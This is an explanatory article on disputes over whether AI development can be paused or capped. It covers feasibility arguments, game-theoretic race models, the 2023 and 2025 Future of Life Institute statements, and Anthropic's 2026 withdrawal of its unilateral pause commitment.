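# Disputes over whether AI development can be halted or capped

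## What it means to call a halt or a cap infeasible

Since 2023, researchers, company heads and politicians have proposed many ways to restrain the development of artificial intelligence (AI). A pause would temporarily stop work on more capable systems. A cap would forbid development past a set level, and pacing would slow development without stopping it. Some proposals involve unilateral restraint, where one company or country holds back regardless of what its rivals do. Others involve coordinated restraint, where each party holds back only if the others do too.

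A common answer is that it cannot be done. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that most criticism of a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work, takes this form. People who favour restraint worry about the same thing. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks the case for an idealised slowdown is quite strong, and that the hard questions concern which versions of it are feasible and desirable in practice. (Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself.)

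### How developers make a model, and where a limit could act

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. The numbers start out random. A developer feeds the model trillions of words, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. In later rounds the model attempts tasks, and the algorithm strengthens whatever scored well. Each such process is called a training run. Frontier developers are the companies whose models are among the most capable.

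Processing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter for every word fragment in the data. Inference, which means running the trained model, takes about two FLOP per parameter for every fragment the model reads or writes.

Training a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens (fragments of text) takes 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A chip that delivers 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP a second would need about 9,500 years to do this, so the developer uses 35,000 linked chips and finishes in 100 days. Generating a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, or five seconds of work for one chip, although the model is too big for one chip's memory and a copy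 might occupy sixteen. Someone who has obtained the weights can therefore run one copy without the enormous number of chips that a company needs to serve a billion users.

Governments can restrain AI development at three points: compute, training and deployment. They can control who makes chips, who buys them, and who may build data centres to house them. They can restrict training runs, for instance by forbidding those above a compute threshold. They can also control who may run or sell the resulting models. Frontier training happens at a few very large sites, whereas a leaked model can run at any number of small ones. A model that a company keeps off the market still exists inside the company.

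Carlsmith considers AI development's dependence on large amounts of compute from one very specific supply chain a significant source of leverage. But algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get the same result with less compute, reduces this leverage, and research into methods is much harder to monitor than a building full of chips. If better methods halved the compute required every year (an invented rate), then after three years the 35,000-chip run would need fewer than 4,400 chips, and any compute that had escaped the limit would be eight times as effective.

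### Five claims in one phrase

Suppose a parliament is debating a two-year ban on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and five witnesses all testify that it can't be done.

People who call a halt or a cap on AI development infeasible can mean different things. An engineer might mean that a company could split a training run across several sites without anyone noticing. This could be tested by having one team try to hide runs from another and counting how often it succeeds. A trade minister might mean that a neighbouring country will carry on regardless, which depends on what that country is building and what it would accept in exchange for stopping. An economist might expect a ban to cost 2 percent of national income and consider that too much, but that judgment depends on how much harm the ban would prevent. A lawyer might believe that competition law forbids companies from agreeing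 to hold back. She may well be right, but parliament can amend the law. A party whip might mean that only 140 legislators support a ban that needs 200 votes. The engineer's test wouldn't resolve that problem, though a serious accident might.

The engineer's claim is about technical feasibility: whether anyone could define, monitor and enforce the limit if governments wanted it. The minister and the whip are talking about political feasibility: whether those with the power to impose the limit would agree to it and keep to it. The economist's claim is arguably about cost rather than feasibility, and sometimes every alternative to a costly plan costs more. In *The feasibility issue*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Southwood points out that one can always grant that a plan would be extremely costly and still ask whether it is infeasible.

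Southwood also lists ways people mistakenly judge a proposal infeasible. They may confuse being infeasible with being unlikely or wrong. Or they may substitute a different proposal. For example, they judge a carbon-neutral economy infeasible when they are really thinking of a carbon-neutral economy without higher petrol prices. The AI equivalent would be rejecting a cap because it would be impossible to catch every violation, when the proposal only required catching the large ones.

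Actual disputes mix these claims. After several company heads called for pacing in September 2026, Leicht and Singer (2026) separated the obstacles in much the same way in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* The industry had no agreed standard for a limit, which might apply to capabilities, to compute, or to how a company divides its resources between serving existing models and building new ones. It would also need a way to check compliance. The government would have to want pacing, remove regulatory barriers to coordination, and bind any company that refused to join.

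Solving these problems one at a time may not be enough. Hamlin (2017) stresses in *Feasibility Four Ways* that several actions can each be feasible alone but not together. Carlsmith gives what looks like an example. An international body could perhaps evaluate models and approve the next step in development, and states could keep their algorithms secret from each other, but he expects doing both to be difficult.

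### Hard and soft constraints

Political philosophers have tried to define this "cannot" more exactly, and most later writers start from the account in *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012). A hard constraint, such as a law of logic or physics, rules an outcome out. A soft constraint, such as an economic system or a political culture, makes the outcome less likely but can change. On the yes-or-no test, an outcome is feasible if no hard constraint rules it out. On the graded test, its feasibility depends on how likely the agent would be to succeed if they tried, given the soft constraints.

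Lawford-Smith (2013), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, puts this in symbols. An outcome O is feasible in the yes-or-no sense if some agent has an available action A for which P(O | A) > 0. Its degree of feasibility is the highest value of P(O | A) among the actions available to any agent. She thinks the yes-or-no test rules out little in politics, because hardly any serious proposal breaks a law of nature. That seems right for AI, since no law of nature prevents governments from switching off data centres. Some hard limits are temporary, however. A person who speaks no Portuguese cannot speak it today, but can enrol in a class. Similarly, a treaty that depends on an inspection device nobody has built cannot work today, but may become possible if someone builds the device.

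Lawford-Smith counts other people's unwillingness to act as a soft constraint on what an agent can achieve, but doesn't count the agent's own. In her example, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in, because Australia would need him to act first. Similarly, a campaigner who says that the American government will not accept a cap on AI can be fairly reporting an obstacle, while a president who says so is describing a choice and can be using the claim to evade responsibility for it.

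The philosopher David Wiens, in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, objects that this account, by asking what would happen if agents tried, leaves out whatever keeps them from trying, which in politics is often the whole difficulty. Southwood adds that the account presupposes an agent, while many political questions are about whether a scattered collection of parties could become one. "Humanity should pause", for example, has no obvious agent behind it. Hamlin quotes Patrick Tomlin's remark that "individual won'ts lead (in some sense) to collective can'ts". These objections have force against any quick move from "nobody is physically prevented" to "it is feasible". But they don't remove the difference between fixed and changeable obstacles, as Silva (2019) argues in reply to Wiens in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*. Silva's best example is same-sex marriage in the United States,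 which a forecaster in 1988 would have been right to call very unlikely but wrong to call impossible. Support rose from 12.6 percent of Americans that year to 54.9 percent in 2014, and same-sex marriage became legal nationwide the year after.

A speaker who offers an obstacle as a reason to stop discussing a proposal treats it as fixed, while one who says what would remove it, and at what sacrifice, treats it as negotiable. When Beijing dismissed the calls for pacing in September 2026, Singer treated the refusal as negotiable, saying that it probably reflected current geopolitics and might change if Chinese companies began to see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Removing an obstacle can still require too great a sacrifice. In *Justice and Feasibility*, Gilabert (2017) warns against taking as fixed what deliberate action could change, but equally against pursuing outcomes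 with almost no chance of success. In his example, desperate strikers should ask for the 10 percent raise they will probably get rather than the 20 percent they probably won't.

### The race as a payoff table

The minister's claim, that rivals will not join, is the most common one, and it can be stated precisely as a game in which two sides, A and B, each choose to restrain or to race. If both restrain, each gets 6. If both race, each gets 4. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If either side races, there is also a 15 percent chance of a disaster that hits both equally. Roussel and colleagues use the same 15 percent, taken from surveys of AI researchers; the other numbers are invented.

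Suppose first that both sides put the loss from a disaster at 20. The expected loss is 0.15 × 20 = 3, so each side's payoff is 3 lower in every outcome where someone races. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| Loss of 20 | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | −3, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, −3 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of −3 if the other races. Both sides therefore race and get 1, though both would have preferred the 6 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If both sides instead put the loss at 40, the expected loss is 6.

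| Loss of 40 | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | −6, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, −6 | −2, −2 |

If B restrains, A now does better by restraining too. Mutual restraint is stable, meaning neither side gains by abandoning it unilaterally. Mutual racing is also stable, because a side that restrains while the other races gets −6. Restraint becomes the better response to restraint when the loss exceeds about 27, because 10 − 0.15 × loss then falls below 6.

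Much of the argument about whether a race is inevitable is about which payoffs the competitors face. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma and concludes that competition drives safety down to the minimum. But it defines each side's payoff as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, with no term for a disaster that both would suffer, so a side that stops alone always does worse. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that governments care about relative power now and discount the shared danger.

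Roussel and colleagues add the danger to the analysis and find four possible "worlds". Two correspond to the tables above. In another, both sides pause because the perceived harm from a catastrophe is so great. In the last, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Racing is hardest to avoid when the two are nearly level. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so their optimism about how perceptions are moving deserves some caution. But economists with no such affiliation reach a result with a similar structure.

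*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint, or pacing, is not. At moderate risk both are equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. Pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities before releasing them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

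### Forecasts that change the outcome

In the second table, A's best choice depends on how likely A thinks B is to show restraint. If A puts that probability at *q*, the expected payoff is 6*q* − 6(1 − *q*) for restraint and 4*q* − 2(1 − *q*) for racing, so restraint is better only if *q* is above two thirds. If each side thinks the other is 70 percent likely to hold back, both hold back. If advisers then persuade both governments that the true figure is 60 percent, both race, and each sees the other behave in a way that seems to support the advisers' forecast. No forecast could have this effect in the first table, because racing is better at every value of *q*.

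*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this argument about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human abilities in every area. The paper warns that treating a rival's race as inevitable may provoke it, and that a country that refrains from racing makes its opponents substantially less likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the point to China. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The paper adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed. People disagree about whether Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China, which is an empirical question. Even if he is wrong, the mechanism can operate wherever two sides would both accept restraint but doubt each other.

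Believing that a limit is infeasible can also make it so more slowly. Southwood notes that people tend not to deliberate about options they have already judged infeasible. If governments believe that nobody could verify a limit, they have little reason to fund research into verification, and the limit stays unverifiable. Even the engineer's claim, which looks like a plain fact about technology, then partly results from what people believed a few years earlier.

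Optimism is still risky, because the worst payoff in the second table, −6, goes to a side that restrains itself because it is mistaken about its rival. A rival can easily offer reassurances whether or not it means to race, so a government with *q* at one half has good reason to ask for evidence that is hard to fake.

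## The open letters of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published the best-known proposal for a pause, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange this quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance. The letter did not specify how to measure "more powerful" or how to verify that a laboratory had stopped.

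Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the letter's launch, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed, as did three researchers from Google's DeepMind, according to The Decoder. The total eventually passed 31,000. But the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, no leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Companies kept accelerating and invested heavily in infrastructure, according to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

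### The objections of 2023

Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind at the time, later explained why he had refused to sign. He said a pause by the signatories alone was no use because the whole world, including China, would have to stop. He also asked who would have monitored it.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, developed both points in an online debate in September 2023, which Scott Alexander summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. She predicted that governments outside the pause would try to get ahead while they could, and that the least safety-conscious researchers would join laboratories there, perhaps working remotely. Alexander describes a similar problem among companies. Those that care most about safety are the most likely to comply, so a weakly enforced pause mainly hurts them. These are strong objections to unilateral restraint. The letter's signatories asked for coordinated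 restraint, which would avoid the problem, but they offered nothing that would bring China in.

Belrose expected some laboratories in pausing countries to train models illegally on hardware abroad, and others to stay within the law by exploiting the definition of a forbidden model, for example by building one that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently. She also thought enforcement would get harder as hardware became cheaper and smaller.

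Another objection was that a pause would lead to a sudden jump when it ended, a problem known as a compute overhang. Chips would keep improving while training stopped, and companies would then rush to use all the hardware progress at once. Alexander points out that gradual progress lets developers find and fix problems in relatively simple systems first. Hassabis made the same objection using a hypothetical ten-year moratorium, but the size of the jump depends heavily on the length of the pause. If the computation that a dollar buys doubles every two years (a round figure), it grows by 19 percent in six months and 32-fold in ten years. Companies could make the jump larger by stockpiling chips, but better chips alone would have added little over the six-month pause that the letter requested.

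Six months also looked too short to achieve anything. According to Alexander, most people expected companies to need longer than that to prepare their next big training run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so OpenAI could perhaps have complied with almost no change to its plans. A longer pause would answer this objection, but it would be harder to enforce and make the overhang bigger.

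### Profitable technologies under restraint

Three months before the letter, the researcher Katja Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), which challenged the idea that trying to slow AI was futile. She complained that people worried about extinction were much more ambitious about some plans than others. They had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing down as unrealistic because it required coordinating many people. She also noticed a habit of treating any limited effect as no effect, such as dismissing a delay because it can't last forever.

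Her main evidence is a list of technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value, but whose progress or uptake people slowed over concerns about safety or ethics. It includes nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, and the cloning and genetic modification of humans. She writes that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. In the 1970s, researchers who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms organised a moratorium on their own work, followed by guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.

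The genetic modification of humans is probably her best example, because competing countries have barely pursued it, even without explicit coordination. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, China imprisoned him. But the world found out only after the girls were born, so the case is better evidence of punishment than of detection. The incentive was also weaker than it is for AI, because any national advantage from edited children would take decades to appear, and no government had reason to fear that a rival's programme would overtake it within a few years.

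Nuclear power is a harder test because it was already a large industry. American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for about three decades after the late 1970s. Safety regulation was one cause, along with rising costs and slower growth in demand for electricity. But France built most of its reactors in those decades, and China now has more than fifty. So a country can stall a valuable technology for a generation, but other countries won't necessarily follow, which is what critics of a unilateral AI pause fear.

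The September debate covered similar precedents. Gerald Monroe thought nuclear weapons showed that a pause was impossible, because many countries had built them. David Manheim applied a looser test, asking whether restraint had made a difference rather than whether it had stopped everyone. He replied that some arms treaties had worked and that fewer countries had the bomb than would have without international cooperation. He also cited the bans on human cloning and on CFCs, the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, however, whereas a government that wants the most capable AI has no obvious substitute.

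I think Grace's list refutes the general claim that people always build whatever is profitable. Anyone who calls advanced AI inevitable needs to argue from something specific to AI, such as its military value or how fast a lead might grow.

Grace also disputes that a rival's racing obliges everyone else to race. In one version of a simple model she built, a developer that works only on safety reduces its chance of finishing first from 50 percent to zero. Its rival does no safety work but benefits from half of the developer's. Working only on safety is still the developer's best choice, because making the rival's system safer is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Grace says her models probably aren't very good. This result also depends on the rival using the safety research.

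### What the debaters agreed on

Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted the September 2023 debate, and everyone involved thought AI was dangerous. Astral Codex Ten reports at least some agreement on what a successful pause would require. Governments would ban frontier models, such as those trained with more compute than GPT-4, while allowing smaller ones. They would enforce the ban at home by monitoring high-performance chips, and abroad by refusing to export those chips to countries that didn't take part.

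The participants disagreed about whether a pause could work, whether it would do any good, and when it should start and end. The organisers could not find anyone to defend the letter's proposal, a plain six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Alexander describes the letter as a compromise that people signed to express support for other positions.

One alternative was to wait until dangerous AI was close, then pause for as long as the most careful developers' lead allowed. If the West were two years ahead of China, it could pause for slightly under two years. A leading laboratory could in theory do this alone, but it would have to know how close the danger was and how large its lead was. Manheim preferred to pause until governments had set up an agency like the American drug regulator to examine new frontier models. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop. Alexander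 thought that might delay advanced AI by a few decades, until better chips and algorithmic progress made it possible to train it on almost any computer. Belrose opposed any pause.

Matthew Barnett worried that governments would find a pause hard to end, and pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that had become permanent, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests. He argued that an indefinite pause would either collapse, releasing a huge overhang, or need increasingly draconian international pressure to keep it going. Alexander doubted that governments would go that far, but he wasn't entirely reassured, remarking that people a century ago would have said only a hypercompetent police state could stop California from building houses.

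Afterwards Manheim wrote that many opponents had been arguing against something supporters were not proposing. Monroe had persuaded him that a full moratorium would be harder than he had thought, but not that it would take a series of extremely improbable events. He also concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. If he is right, evidence about how safe AI systems are could shift people's views on pausing.

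### The superintelligence statement of 2025

The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025, with a much shorter text. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and set two conditions for lifting it. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in". The text sets no time limit or compute threshold.

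Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed again. The new names included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the retired admiral Mike Mullen. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Duke and Duchess of Sussex were also among the new signatories. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, soon counted more than 50,000 signatures, and the institute's website later showed about 134,000.

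Signatories described the proposal differently. One, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His remark appears in the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's website now lists under a later date.

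The Future of Life Institute published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults, at the same time. In the poll, 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Some 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and only 5 percent wanted development "as quickly as possible".

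Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used that last figure to claim that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but the 95 percent includes everyone who didn't choose the fastest option. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results, in which 16 percent of adults accepted continued development of superhuman AI under current conditions. I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers, because a campaigning organisation released the poll and respondents answered after reading about benefits and risks. But YouGov had also found majority support for restraint, with 58 to 61 percent in favour of a six-month pause.

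Bryson Gillette found that 67 percent of the same respondents thought superhuman AI would be developed and 23 percent thought something would prevent it. Among those who knew most about what AI can already do, 77 percent expected it to be developed. But the question was about what will happen, and someone can expect a technology to arrive while believing that governments could stop it.

### Replies that nobody could carry it out

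Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped to write the Trump administration's AI plan, became the statement's most prominent critic. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, Ball argued that a ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence, and that any definition would probably cover systems people want, such as one that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics. He also argued that researchers can't meet the condition for lifting the ban, learning whether superintelligence is safe, without building at least large parts of it, so somebody would need special permission to do so. He said this would create a monopoly, possibly a global cartel of governments, which could itself be dangerous. He also doubted that countries would cooperate.

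Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. Like drug makers, companies would have to satisfy independent experts that a powerful system met safety standards, and a system would fail if its makers could not show that they could control it. He did not accept that China would race ahead regardless, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company build something that might overthrow it.

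This answers part of the objection about definitions but, as Ball pointed out, it does so by replacing a ban with a licensing system. He objected to licensing too, because regulators find it hard to test a general-purpose system for every possible harm, and industries that fear competition from AI could use the process to block useful products. Those objections are mostly about the burdens licensing would impose. He said he would have reacted less strongly to a proposal for companies to give safety guarantees based on tests.

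Other supporters thought it was too early to demand details. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* recounts a discussion in which Tegmark observed that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Alexander likewise defended statements of intent as a way to show that many people care, after which experts can work out a plan. Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. That seems right to me, but the comparison still shows that lacking a plan at the outset is a poor reason to call a goal infeasible, even though it doesn't show that a workable plan exists.

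Mindplex's opinion piece *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* took a harder line, arguing that if governments outlaw superintelligence, only outlaws will develop it. That assumes outlaws could obtain the necessary compute unnoticed, a technical question the slogan doesn't settle.

### Whether a pause in 2023 would have helped

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said of stopping AI development that "it's just not possible", citing geopolitical adversaries and the trillions of dollars of capital opposed to a halt. But in September 2026 he called for a slower pace, as Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. That year he also gave a different objection to the pause proposed in 2023, which was that it had made little sense because the time could not have been used.

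Belrose had made a similar argument in 2023, saying that safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on and that earlier theorising had led the field into dead ends. The argument is weaker against the letter's other aims, since governments could have used six months to start building regulators and auditing bodies however advanced the models were. Amodei's objection concerns the usefulness of a pause rather than its feasibility, so it would apply even if every laboratory in the world had agreed to stop.

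## Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause on its own

Six months after the 2023 open letter, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to pause development on its own if its safety precautions fell behind its models. It never paused under the promise and withdrew it in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone could make the world less safe.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published on 19 September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. Each level is a set of precautions against misuse of a model and theft of its weights, and more capable models need a higher level. If Anthropic could build stronger models before it could take the matching precautions, it would stop scaling or delay release. Anthropic defined scaling to include better algorithms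 as well as more compute, so it could not avoid a pause by improving its methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the pause commitment as perhaps the most notable part of the policy, and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

The promise had exceptions, which changed between versions of the policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. At first Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could also lower its safeguards if another developer was passing a danger threshold without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025)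 still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

Under the policy, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, including automated filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of the policy at Anthropic but gives his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, believes the filters would be easier to bypass if the policy hadn't forced many departments to cooperate. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted similar frameworks.

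The next levels looked much harder to meet, because staff generally understood them to require protecting the weights from state-backed hackers. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the protections ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something equally drastic. He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not reached those capabilities, because the company would have to stop if they had.

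Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons when it announced the change: American politics had turned against regulation, and the evidence of danger was ambiguous. Claude models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time the studies finished.

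### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that all developers make a strong argument that even hackers backed by leading states couldn't steal or use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep thorough records of its internal AI development and systematically test its models' behaviour. The company hopes to advance the industry recommendations but won't commit to following them alone.

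Two new kinds of document partly make up for the lost promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger of its models, including some it uses only internally. If Anthropic decides to go ahead despite a high level of risk across the industry, partly because rivals' models would pose the risk anyway, it must compare itself with those rivals in the report and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report.

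What remains of the pause is in Appendix A, which lists three situations. The last row below is the case they leave over.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it have to delay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
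| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| It has no clear lead, and some competitor lacks strong safeguards | Nothing specific | No |

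The last row describes a race, which is when keeping a promise to stop would put a developer at the greatest disadvantage. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has also reversed its default. It used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts from looser ones and tightens them only if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in, and in those cases the new default favours carrying on, whereas the old one favoured stopping.

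Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and left the three situations unchanged. Version 3.1, in April, added that the company might pause in other cases too and would "strongly consider" it, but did not promise to. The trigger for the first two rows changed more. In version 3.0, a model was highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under the July text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the threshold is met if either the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. In the company's illustration, if training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold gain, doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain. If AI sped up research dramatically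 but other factors kept the overall pace constant, the doubling test would not be met, and both promises to delay could remain untriggered.

### Would a lone pause help?

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced. More careful ones could then no longer study safety at the frontier or use their position for the public's benefit. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but it dropped its promise because it thinks the situation is likely enough to prepare for.

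None of this means that Anthropic could not pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported. The company did cite a real technical limit, based on a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". But the old policy required Anthropic to stop if a safeguard was missing, and stopping requires no new technology. In its later report *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic called a lone pause achievable immediately. On Lawford-Smith's account of feasibility, a company's unwillingness does not count as an obstacle. The argument therefore depends on whether a lone pause would do any good.

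It assumes, first, that rivals would continue. They probably would, since no leading laboratory paused in 2023. Karnofsky says that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would at least prefer joint restraint. He names no companies, though, and says this could change. Several company heads called for pacing in September 2026, which shows some interest in slowing down together but doesn't show that they would have followed Anthropic if it had stopped alone.

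Even if every rival continued, the fastest one would set the pace, and it might be fairly careful rather than the least careful of them. If Anthropic were ahead when it stopped, the frontier would also not advance until a rival caught up.

The argument also assumes that a company loses influence if it pauses. Karnofsky compares pausing to offering a draw, which is more credible from a player who might win. He thinks a lone pause in the political climate of early 2026 would have made Anthropic look deluded and helped its competitors recruit and raise money. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and could have spurred others to act. There is no test case, and much would depend on what evidence the company could show. Karnofsky accepts that a lone pause may be right in some future circumstances, but he objects to promising one in advance because he doubts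 that anyone can specify those circumstances well enough.

The last assumption is that safety research requires frontier models. This is a weak objection to a short pause, because a company that stops training keeps its existing models, researchers and chips. Carlsmith notes that a developer who drops out of the race can continue safety research and would probably have more resources for it. The objection is stronger against a pause of several years, because new dangers may appear only in models the company doesn't have, and it would have less money for research if it stopped selling its newest models. This is a reason to limit how long a company pauses alone, though the limit also depends on how long a paused leader would stay ahead.

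### A broken promise

The blogger Zvi gave Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promise, but argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on it. In a reaction collected there, Ó hÉigeartaigh said the whole point of a commitment is that others can count on it when conditions are unfavourable. He also accused Anthropic of having used its commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to regulation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, could recall only one exception to a pattern of companies promising expensive safety measures and reneging when it was time to pay for them.

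Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and Karnofsky says that a substantial voluntary pause was never one of his main goals for it. But he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Oliver Habryka, who helps to run the forum LessWrong, wrote in a discussion there of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that he and others had presented the commitments as more binding than they were, and called this poor judgement.

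Karnofsky and Habryka are closer on the main question than their tone suggests. Karnofsky doesn't believe such a policy will make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own, and he agrees that safety can't be left to the companies. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it but should answer for breaking its word. The episode is strong evidence that a company won't keep a pledge once doing so threatens its place at the frontier. It's weaker evidence against voluntary measures in general, because the ASL-3 protections took a lot of work and Anthropic has kept them.

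Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They think Anthropic could otherwise have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred an open withdrawal, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker pledge without the new reports, and they note that Anthropic largely judges its own progress.

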